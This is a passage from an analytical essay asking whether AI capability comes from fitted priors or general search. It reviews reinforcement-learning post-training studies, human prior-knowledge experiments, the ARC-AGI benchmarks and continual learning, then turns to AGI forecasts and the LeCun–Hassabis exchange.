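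AlphaGo Zero could learn from random play because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players are terrible. A weak model may fail every attempt at a hard mathematics problem, which leaves it no success to learn from.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much reinforcement learning depends on early successes by rewarding four models for producing a particular movie quotation. A model that already produced it in 3.5 percent of samples learned to do so almost every time. One that started at 0.5 percent reached 10 percent, and one that started at 0.3 percent reached only 0.7 percent. The largest model never produced the quotation, so it never got a reward. When the researchers first taught the 0.3 percent model the quotation, raising its starting rate to 8 percent, reinforcement learning took it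 to 92.5 percent.

### Better at one attempt, worse at many

If reinforcement learning only makes a pretrained model's existing solutions more frequent, the pretrained model should, with enough attempts, solve every problem that the reinforcement-trained model can. Researchers test this with pass@k, the average chance of solving a problem within k attempts.

Suppose a pretrained model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 1 percent chance for each problem in the other half. Reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 80 percent and lowers the second to zero, because it trains the model to always take the approach that worked on the first half.

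| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 37% | 53% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is seven times as good with one attempt, but the pretrained model overtakes it before the twentieth.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such a crossover on every benchmark they used. For mathematics, they compared pretrained models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The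 researchers found the same pattern for programming problems and mathematical questions about images. In one training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did not have this limit in their tests and raised pass@k at every k they measured. This fits the sampling argument, since a student model can learn from solutions it would never have produced itself.

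The finding looks less like a fixed limit when measured in bits. Finding a solution within 1,024 independent attempts takes at most about 10 bits of search, so the curves suggest that reinforcement learning rarely contributed more than that to any one solution. But 9.6 bits is enough to raise a success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 10. That improvement can make a useless model useful when there is no checker to pick the right answer out of a thousand.

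### What pass@k can hide

Guessing can also produce a crossover. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but its muddled attempts end in the right number one time in a hundred. Its pass@256 is 92 percent. If reinforcement learning makes its reasoning more consistent, so that it reaches the same wrong number every time, its pass@256 drops to zero. The curve shows a large loss, although the model couldn't solve the problem before training either.

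*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a trained model did solve mathematics problems that the pretrained model could not. However, a language model judged the reasoning and could have made mistakes.

Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the pretrained model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing also doesn't easily explain the programming results, because a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests.

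### Rewards by coin toss

Training with rewards that carry no information gives more direct evidence of what the prior contributes. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models.

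Shao and colleagues trace the gain to GRPO's limit on the ratio by which one update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a word with a probability of 50 percent can rise to 60 percent, but a word at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. They argue that the limit can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. For example, the model already reasoned in program code, without running it, in 65 percent of its answers, and that share rose to over 90 percent.

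Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem's text, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. The gains also largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores instead. They compare the numbers in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results for the same models, and argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

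Contamination can't explain all the gains from random rewards, though. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, suggest that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, which would also explain gains on uncontaminated tests. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, then found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, using publicly released snapshots from throughout the training of OLMo 2, an open model. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, accuracy started at 2.5 percent, and correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Shortly afterward, once the model had begun training on selected high-quality data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

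That average came from four of eight runs, which reached 59 to 77.5 percent. The effect was also unstable. Random rewards raised accuracy by more than 10 points on average at only three of the twelve later snapshots, and they lowered it at some. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so where accuracy rose, the ability must have come from the model and its prompts. In one test, the researchers replaced every arithmetic question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs still went from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent.

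Random rewards can also strengthen a bad tendency. When Clay and colleagues used them to train an OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on grade-school problems fell from 86 to about 32 percent. A Qwen model improved when trained on a similarly narrow set of prompts, but when trained on a broad set of 10,000 chat prompts, it gained almost nothing on one mathematics test and did worse on another.

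A model's score before reinforcement learning poorly predicts how much training can improve it. Two of the OLMo 2 snapshots started at 3.5 percent accuracy, but with correct rewards the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. Perhaps the second snapshot produced correct answers more often when sampled, which a score based on its most probable answer wouldn't show. But Mao and colleagues trained another pair of snapshots on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the later snapshot still gained more. Pretraining apparently affects how a model learns from responses as well as which responses it samples.

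### Inheriting the habit of search

Pretraining can supply ways of searching. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models of about the same size on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percent.

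Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed four reasoning habits more often than Llama: checking results, abandoning approaches that fail, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. After fine-tuning on examples of these habits, Llama caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, while filler text of the same length didn't help.

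Llama therefore lacked a procedure for generating and testing candidates, and knowing more answers would not have supplied it. This complicates the simple contrast between priors and search, because the useful prior here was a disposition to search. The examples all came from Countdown and could have taught habits specific to that game, but Llama also matched Qwen after further pretraining on general mathematical text that the researchers had filtered to contain more of the four habits.

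### When pretraining is known

Outsiders can't easily tell what reinforcement learning adds to a commercial model because they don't know what was in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models themselves, on synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

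On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. It also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model had almost always failed. Training on problems that were much too hard produced no such gains.

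Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested standard mathematics and programming tasks, which pretraining covers well and on which a pretrained model given many attempts leaves little room for improvement. The opposing studies used tasks that pretraining hardly covers. One of them, ProRL (2025), prolonged reinforcement learning and reported progress on synthetic reasoning tasks where the starting model was weak.

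If the sampling argument is right, training should work best on problems of intermediate difficulty, and the problems should get harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a sequence can raise pass@k even at large k, which ordinary training can't do because the problems that most require new reasoning give no reward.

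Partial credit can also help a model learn to solve problems it rarely gets right. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9 percent of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2 percent, while giving credit for any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2 percent. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behavior that the starting model almost never shows. That seems right for rare behavior, but this model could already solve the problem occasionally. A version that they had first trained to avoid the right answer stayed at zero even with partial credit, although it relearned some of the intermediate steps.

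### Making new skills out of old ones

A model that can apply two functions separately may still fail to apply one to the result of the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions this way, which they call a genuinely new skill. Training a model to predict the next token of the same data did not teach it.

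Two studies from 2026 found that reinforcement learning did little to teach models to combine steps unless they had already seen examples of combined steps. *Select and Improve* tested models on chains of algebraic calculations. A model that had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning improved greatly at chains of three to five parts, but one that had learned only the separate calculations didn't improve at all. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, models applied four text transformations in a row, such as shifting letters or changing case. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 percent. With warm-up training on composed examples, it reached about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50.

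If the four steps are independent, a model that completes the chain 3 percent of the time gets each step right about 42 percent of the time, and one that completes it 40 percent of the time gets each step right about 80 percent of the time. A modest difference per step can therefore determine whether a long chain ever earns a reward. This may explain part of the conflict with Yuan and colleagues, whose models perhaps composed functions correctly by chance often enough for training to work.

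The kind of combination also matters. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. On new combinations of features it had practiced, such as a moving box with gravity, its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70 percent. It stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models were much worse at combining mathematical skills, even though they often scored above 69 percent on the individual skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* argues that the results differ because parts of a simulator can simply be put together, while combining two mathematical skills often takes a new idea.

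*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also uses Countdown, but represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations, which reveals patterns that pass@k alone would not. Models trained only by reinforcement learning could solve puzzles with more numbers, and with differently shaped trees, than any they had trained on. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to have trouble with some lopsided ones.

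As of late 2026, the crossover that Yue and colleagues found still seems to describe ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problems well. It no longer supports a general claim that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities. Researchers still disagree about whether models can learn to compose skills without composed examples, and they have mostly studied small models. OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics results don't show whether reinforcement learning extends the abilities of the strongest models, because the company disclosed so little about the training.

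### Does trained reasoning carry over to other fields?

The most important question for the strong form of the fitted-prior view is whether reasoning learned in one field also works in others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduced Guru, a set of 92,000 training examples from mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and table interpretation. The effects of reinforcement learning differed greatly between fields. It could draw on the model's existing knowledge in mathematics, programming and science, which pretraining covers well, but was more likely to build new reasoning ability in fields with little coverage. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that pretraining has to leave the model something to learn.

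A model also becomes ready for reinforcement learning at different times during pretraining for different tasks. Mao and colleagues found that at one OLMo 2 snapshot, training with correct rewards could raise accuracy to 97.5 percent on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5 percent on arithmetic. If pretraining had produced a single general readiness to learn reasoning, we would expect the model to become ready for both tasks at closer to the same time.

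Yuan and colleagues found evidence that skill at composing functions can also transfer between tasks. A model that had learned to compose functions in one task could do so in another without any reinforcement learning on composed problems there, but only if earlier training had taught it the second task's basic functions.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much pretraining on a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve problems there. They pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and added a small share of two-operation problems from another, such as teachers in a school. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models equally on both settings, with problems of up to 20 operations. The models failed to learn the second setting when it made up 0.1 percent or less of pretraining, but at 1 percent they learned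 to solve even its 20-operation problems.

In the toy model of training as a budget of bits, b was the amount of training needed to make search one bit better in each new kind of situation. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that b is above zero but could be small, since simple examples making up 1 percent of the pretraining data let the models use long chains of reasoning that they had mostly learned elsewhere. But that 1 percent is about 100 million tokens, and the models also needed practice with a checker in the new setting. The two settings also used the same arithmetic and differed only in wording, a far smaller change than moving from mathematics to law.

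## Is human intelligence a general ability or a well-fitted prior?

People are the best-known example of an agent that can learn almost any job, and they sometimes move between fields as different as mathematics and law. The human case supports the fitted-prior view more than it first seems to, because people start with expectations that suit nearly every environment on Earth, and experts learn most of what they know from other people's earlier work. But the strong form of the view has trouble explaining how the same brain can learn almost any field, including fields that didn't exist when it evolved.

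### A video game without its usual cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on what they already expect. The researchers built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Players were told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The researchers then changed the game's appearance, or in one version how ladders work, but kept the underlying structure and the shortest route the same. Each version had 120 players, and nobody played twice.

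| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders are plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects look misleading, such as a monster drawn as a coin | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
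| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Dummy blocks everywhere disguise the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual cues about objects at all | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing that keys open doors mattered less than seeing which things were objects. In the original game nearly everyone took the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 players did. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to only about 3 minutes. Many players gave up on the version without any visual cues, although the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so its 20-minute average probably understates how hard it was.

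The same expectations can do harm. In another small game, players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

The full game was too large for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller one to an agent that earned extra reward for exploring. The agent needed about 4 million inputs. Hiding what objects meant, where they were or what the player could do with them made no significant difference, since the agent had no prior knowledge of any of these. But it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which treats similar-looking parts of an image similarly.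 This design acts as a prior, which no longer fit the altered game.

### What the players could still learn

People finished a similar small game in about 3,000 inputs with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. Their advantage over the agent fell from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600, which in bits is a drop from 10.4 to only 9.3. The players still had many other expectations, such as that games have goals, that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left, so the remaining nine bits should not be credited to a general learning ability. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the controls in the version without visual cues, they could hardly finish it themselves, even though they had played the earlier version hundreds of times.

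The changes in players' speed during play are more informative, because they show that players learned quickly only when things that looked alike behaved alike. When empty space looked like platforms but the platforms still matched one another, players were slow until they found out which texture was solid, and then they sped up. When every platform looked different, they stayed slow to the end, because nothing they learned about one platform applied to the next.

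This one expectation can be stated in a short sentence, but it can greatly reduce how much a player has to learn. Suppose a game has 20 objects, each either safe or deadly. There are about a million possible combinations, so the player has 20 bits to learn. If the objects come in only three designs, and objects of the same design behave alike, just eight combinations remain, and the player has 3 bits to learn.

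This is good evidence for the weak form of the fitted-prior view. It hardly bears on the strong form, because a rule like "similar things behave alike" is useful in almost every field. So a defender of general ability can count the rule as part of that ability.

### Did evolution supply the prior?

The players were adults, who could have acquired their expectations at any point in life. Dubey and colleagues compared the results with what psychologists know about infants. At about two months, babies expect an object to move as a connected whole. They group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognize individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Losing the expectations that appear earliest slowed the players most. Psychologists call these early expectations about objects, space and other agents core knowledge.

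In his 2019 paper *A Critique of Pure Learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals are born with highly structured brains that let them learn very quickly, and that most animal behavior owes more to the genome than to clever learning algorithms. On this account, evolution was a very long search whose results each animal inherits at birth.

The usual objection is that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each stored a single bit, the brain would hold about 17,000 times as much as the genome, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Zador accepts this and argues that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring the brain.

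The genome's small size is only a limited problem for Zador, because a prior can speed up search greatly with few bits. In the 40-bit planning example, a 30-bit prior made the search a billion times faster, and the genome has room for billions of bits. The example of three designs for 20 objects showed the same effect on a smaller scale. The genome can give a child a tendency to treat speech as important, but it doesn't have room for details such as Finnish vocabulary or contract law.

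### Is training like evolution or like childhood?

Whether human intelligence looks like a general ability or a well-fitted prior also depends on which human process is compared with a model's training. A friend of Ben Amitay's remarked that children learn language from far less data than ChatGPT. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, Amitay's reply, argues that ChatGPT's training should be compared with evolution, its parameters with DNA, and what it picks up in a conversation with what a person learns in a lifetime. On this view, ChatGPT knows about Abraham Lincoln in the way a child knows to pull a hand back from a hot oven, and a child's language learning is a small adjustment to a prior that evolution fitted through the deaths of countless ancestors.

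A commenter objected that evolution has to pass everything through the genome, while pretraining directly sets the parameters the model will use. The commenter estimated that 99.9 percent of what people know, counted in synapses, comes from their own experience. Pretraining would then be more like childhood, and the genome's counterpart would be the few kilobytes of code that define a network's design. Amitay doubted that one can compare the sizes so directly, because a short program can expand into a very long one and many synapses may carry out computations rather than store facts.

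Amitay later withdrew most of the post, calling the belief that a lifetime doesn't provide enough data a "cached thought" and noting that children get a lot of information besides language that helps them learn language. Amitay also distinguished the strength of an inherited prior from its complexity, so we can't infer how much evolution contributed from the size of the genome.

If training a language model resembles evolution, people and models both start with a large prior and learn comparatively little afterward. If it resembles childhood, people have a learning procedure that gets far more out of each experience than gradient descent does, and the genetic instructions for building it take up less than a gigabyte. Childhood seems to me the better comparison for knowledge such as algebra and driving, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. The choice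 of comparison also matters for estimates of how much computation general AI will need, since some of them start from evolution.

### What other people already found out

Human genes have changed fairly little in the past 50,000 years, and for most of that time nobody could write or do algebra. People can do these things now because of accumulated culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people depend less on individual cleverness than on what they learn from others. One of his cases is John Franklin's Arctic expedition, whose 129 men all died in the late 1840s in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice.

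Culture turns the results of search into a prior, much as AlphaGo Zero's training did, except that the search is spread over many lifetimes. A law student is taught that contracts need an offer and an acceptance and doesn't have to discover it. This is consistent with the fitted-prior view, since the student needs years to absorb knowledge that is of little use in chemistry. But chimpanzees raised in human homes learn neither law nor chemistry. Something in the human brain lets people learn either subject, and it can't be knowledge specific to law.

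Yudkowsky's example of people working on the Moon may be weaker evidence of general ability than it seems. The astronauts brought much of Earth with them, including air, pressure, years of training and a radio link to a large team of engineers. The Moon also works much like Earth. Rocks are solid, similar things behave alike, and a dropped hammer falls, only more slowly. In the video game, sideways gravity added about a minute to players' time, while hiding the objects and everything about them added 18 minutes. By that standard, people should adapt easily to the Moon's weaker gravity.

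The Moon example refutes Chollet's claim that human intelligence is specialized in being human. It doesn't show that people could cope where their broadest expectations fail, and Yudkowsky doesn't say they could. Building the rocket is better evidence of generality than walking on the Moon. The engineers relied on centuries of physics, but the people who first worked out that physics had brains that evolved for other purposes.

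### Puzzles that need only core knowledge

Chollet has also tried to measure learning ability separately from prior knowledge. His benchmark series, ARC-AGI, began in 2019 with puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw only on core knowledge, such as the concepts of objects and symmetry. Since every solver is supposed to have this knowledge already, differences in score should reflect how efficiently each one learns.

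Several small systems show that the puzzles need little knowledge. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. They hand-wrote pattern-matchers for core knowledge to guide a search for short programs that explain the examples. The system scored 13.33 percent on the public test of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, for $0.000035 per puzzle. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde scored 44 percent with a small transformer that he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles.

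By December 2026, the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition had scored 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, up from 24 percent a year earlier (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

However, a solver can know more than a benchmark's puzzles require. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that leading models had in effect practiced for the first two versions of ARC. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the Foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given puzzles as grids of numbers in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors that ARC uses for those numbers.

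### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. To keep the games different from one another, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

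The score counts actions and ignores how long the player thinks. For each completed level it is

(actions a typical successful human needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and the official test stops it after five times the human median. Later levels count for more.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, and games that failed went back to the designers. This is a sensible way to build a fair test, but it means that every game fits human priors. The Foundation also claims that human reasoning, unlike that of AI, isn't bound by domain knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with Dubey's experiment, in which players without their usual cues wandered almost at random through a game that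 normally takes two minutes.

AI scores on the semi-private games rose quickly during 2026.

| Reported | Model | Standard setup | Setup with preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
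| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older parts of a long session. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8, uses scores from different setups. The setup can also greatly change a single model's results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

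ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9 percent run about $19,000, or roughly $475 and $340 per game. Human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished. With preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It described each game's objects, coordinates and rules in its own compact notation and planned from that description.

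The software around a model can also supply a prior. With one hand-built program around it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at zero on another, so this prior fitted only some games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more general success in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They made models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what the models had seen, and use it to search for a plan. This is closer to giving a model a method than knowledge of the games.

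The September and December results count against the strong form. In April, the Foundation still tied AI reasoning to fields that the model's training covers well and that offer exact feedback. By September, a model was learning the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people need. Developers may have trained on many similar games, in which case part of this ability is a fitted prior. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not consider Astra AGI.

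### Learning that lasts

Most ARC games take a person a few minutes, but a career change takes years and depends on keeping what one learns. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems don't do this by themselves. Their parameters stay fixed after training, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless something outside the model stores the text.

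Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating people who have it. Suppose a network is trained to imitate another program as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of training. The program improves by changing its own parameters, but the imitator's parameters are frozen once its training ends. Its temporary internal activity alone would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes.

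To illustrate the point, Byrnes imagines a language model with no linear algebra in its training data but with linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because it would have to work up from matrices to matrix multiplication to eigenvectors within a single forward pass, then start over for the next token. Its own notes wouldn't help, because it would understand them no better than the textbooks. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fifth.

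In the main reply, a commenter argued that notes can do more than Byrnes allows. After working out what a matrix is, a model could write an explanation that suits its own way of reading, and the early layers of later passes could then use the idea without working it out again. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't working. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain explanations like these, and that no text could make eigenvectors understandable in one pass to a model that had never seen any linear algebra. The commenter conceded that current models would fail the test, but doubted that automating AI research requires so much new learning.

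Another commenter disagreed with Byrnes about the cause and argued that the limit lies in the transformer's design. Whatever method trained it, a transformer with D layers can carry out at most about D successive learning steps in one pass, though a recurrent network might escape this limit. A third commenter pointed to systems that convert a document directly into a small change in a model's parameters, but Byrnes doesn't count these as real continual learning. A fourth described an experiment in which a network seemed to have learned how to learn by watching another agent's training, but agreed after questioning that the disputed graph didn't show the network outperforming its teacher.

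Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. ARC-AGI-3 is a similar but much easier test, and the reply looks right there. With its parameters frozen, Astra learned new rules and invented a notation for them, and preserving its reasoning raised its score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent at the same reasoning setting. But rules that a person can pick up in minutes don't require many layers of concepts, each built on the last. Byrnes also cited a lack of useful new conceptual frames in AI mathematics, and the October 2026 results have weakened that point, especially if Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games construction. The results don't affect his claim about lasting change, because a model that proves a theorem won't carry what it learned into later sessions unless it gets the proof to read or its developers train it again.

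### Three years of law school

If Byrnes is right, people would have a general learning procedure that runs all their lives, while language models would have a very large prior that stops growing when training ends. His account of people fits what the genome can hold, which is a strong learning procedure and some broad expectations but not the knowledge any profession requires.

The procedure doesn't make people competent in every field at once. A mathematician who turns to law still needs about three years of study, however good they are at proofs. To that extent, the strong form describes individual experts quite well. But three years is short compared with the two decades it took to raise and educate the mathematician, and most of what they learned in that time, such as how to read, argue and follow a long chain of conditions, is useful in law from the first day. In the toy model of training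 as a budget of bits, b for people would be clearly above zero and well below one, and it is that low partly because earlier lawyers wrote the textbooks.

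## What does this imply for forecasts of general intelligence?

If capability comes mostly from fitted priors, AI should become competent in one field after another, starting where data, simulators or ways to check answers are plentiful. If it comes mostly from general search, most fields should follow soon after the first few. The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't clearly support either forecast. AI is far better at some kinds of work than at others, but at least one weaker area, using a computer through its screen, has been improving about as fast as the strong ones, so it looks a few years behind rather than out of reach. The fitted-prior view doesn't imply that general intelligence is far off, because human text may supply a prior broad enough for most office work.

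### Three forecasts

Suppose an agent is 10 bits short of competence in each of three fields, so it would need about a thousand times as many tries as is feasible. Each year of development adds some bits, and the two views differ on how many it adds in each field.

If every field needs its own training, progress depends on what developers can train on. They might gain 10 bits of optimization power a year in programming, where tests check every answer, and 2 in contract law, which has plenty of text but few ways to check answers. In the physical side of nursing, such as lifting patients, they might gain only half a bit. If optimization power comes from general search instead, the gain might be 5 bits a year in every field. A third possibility is that pretraining on human text, combined with varied reinforcement learning, could produce a prior that fits most office work at once. Gains might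 then be 10 bits a year in programming and 5 in law, but still only half a bit in the physical side of nursing.

| Field | Separate training for each field | General search | Broad prior from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| Contract law | 5 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Physical side of nursing | 20 years | 2 years | 20 years |

The last column is a version of the fitted-prior view, since the agent is competent only where its prior fits. But people have written about nearly every desk job, so a prior learned from their writing could cover most of those jobs early. So rapid progress in law would be evidence that each field doesn't need separate training, but it wouldn't show that general search is responsible. Physical work and problems whose solutions nobody has written down would better distinguish the last two columns.

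The rate of half a bit a year in nursing partly reflects what developers choose to pay for. If a company paid thousands of nurses to wear cameras and motion sensors, the rate would rise. Even a perfect searcher would need a robot that could lift a patient, so the two-year figure in that row holds only if such a robot exists.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us, and he called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts the exchange.

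Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, covers all computable environments. Hassabis claims only that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, and he says the same of foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie today's chatbots. He also accepts the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems, that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it learns.

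Neither position implies a date for general intelligence. Forecasters need to know how many fields a system can learn in a reasonable time, and neither position settles that. A system can be general in Hassabis's sense and still be too slow to be useful, as Levin search is. But Hassabis also pointed out that people invented chess and built 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, so their specialized origin didn't stop them from learning many other things.

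LeCun's main example was chess. He says humans "suck" at it because they lack the memory to explore a large tree of moves. This is an odd example for the fitted-prior view, because the weakness he describes is a shortage of runtime search, which grandmasters make up for with years of learned pattern recognition. The example shows that people are poor at one kind of search, which hardly anyone would deny.

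His skepticism about early AGI depends more on a separate argument, that the physical world is too complicated to learn through models that break everything into tokens. He noted that computers could do calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can. His argument could be right even if office work turns out to be easy to automate.

### One system or many specialists?

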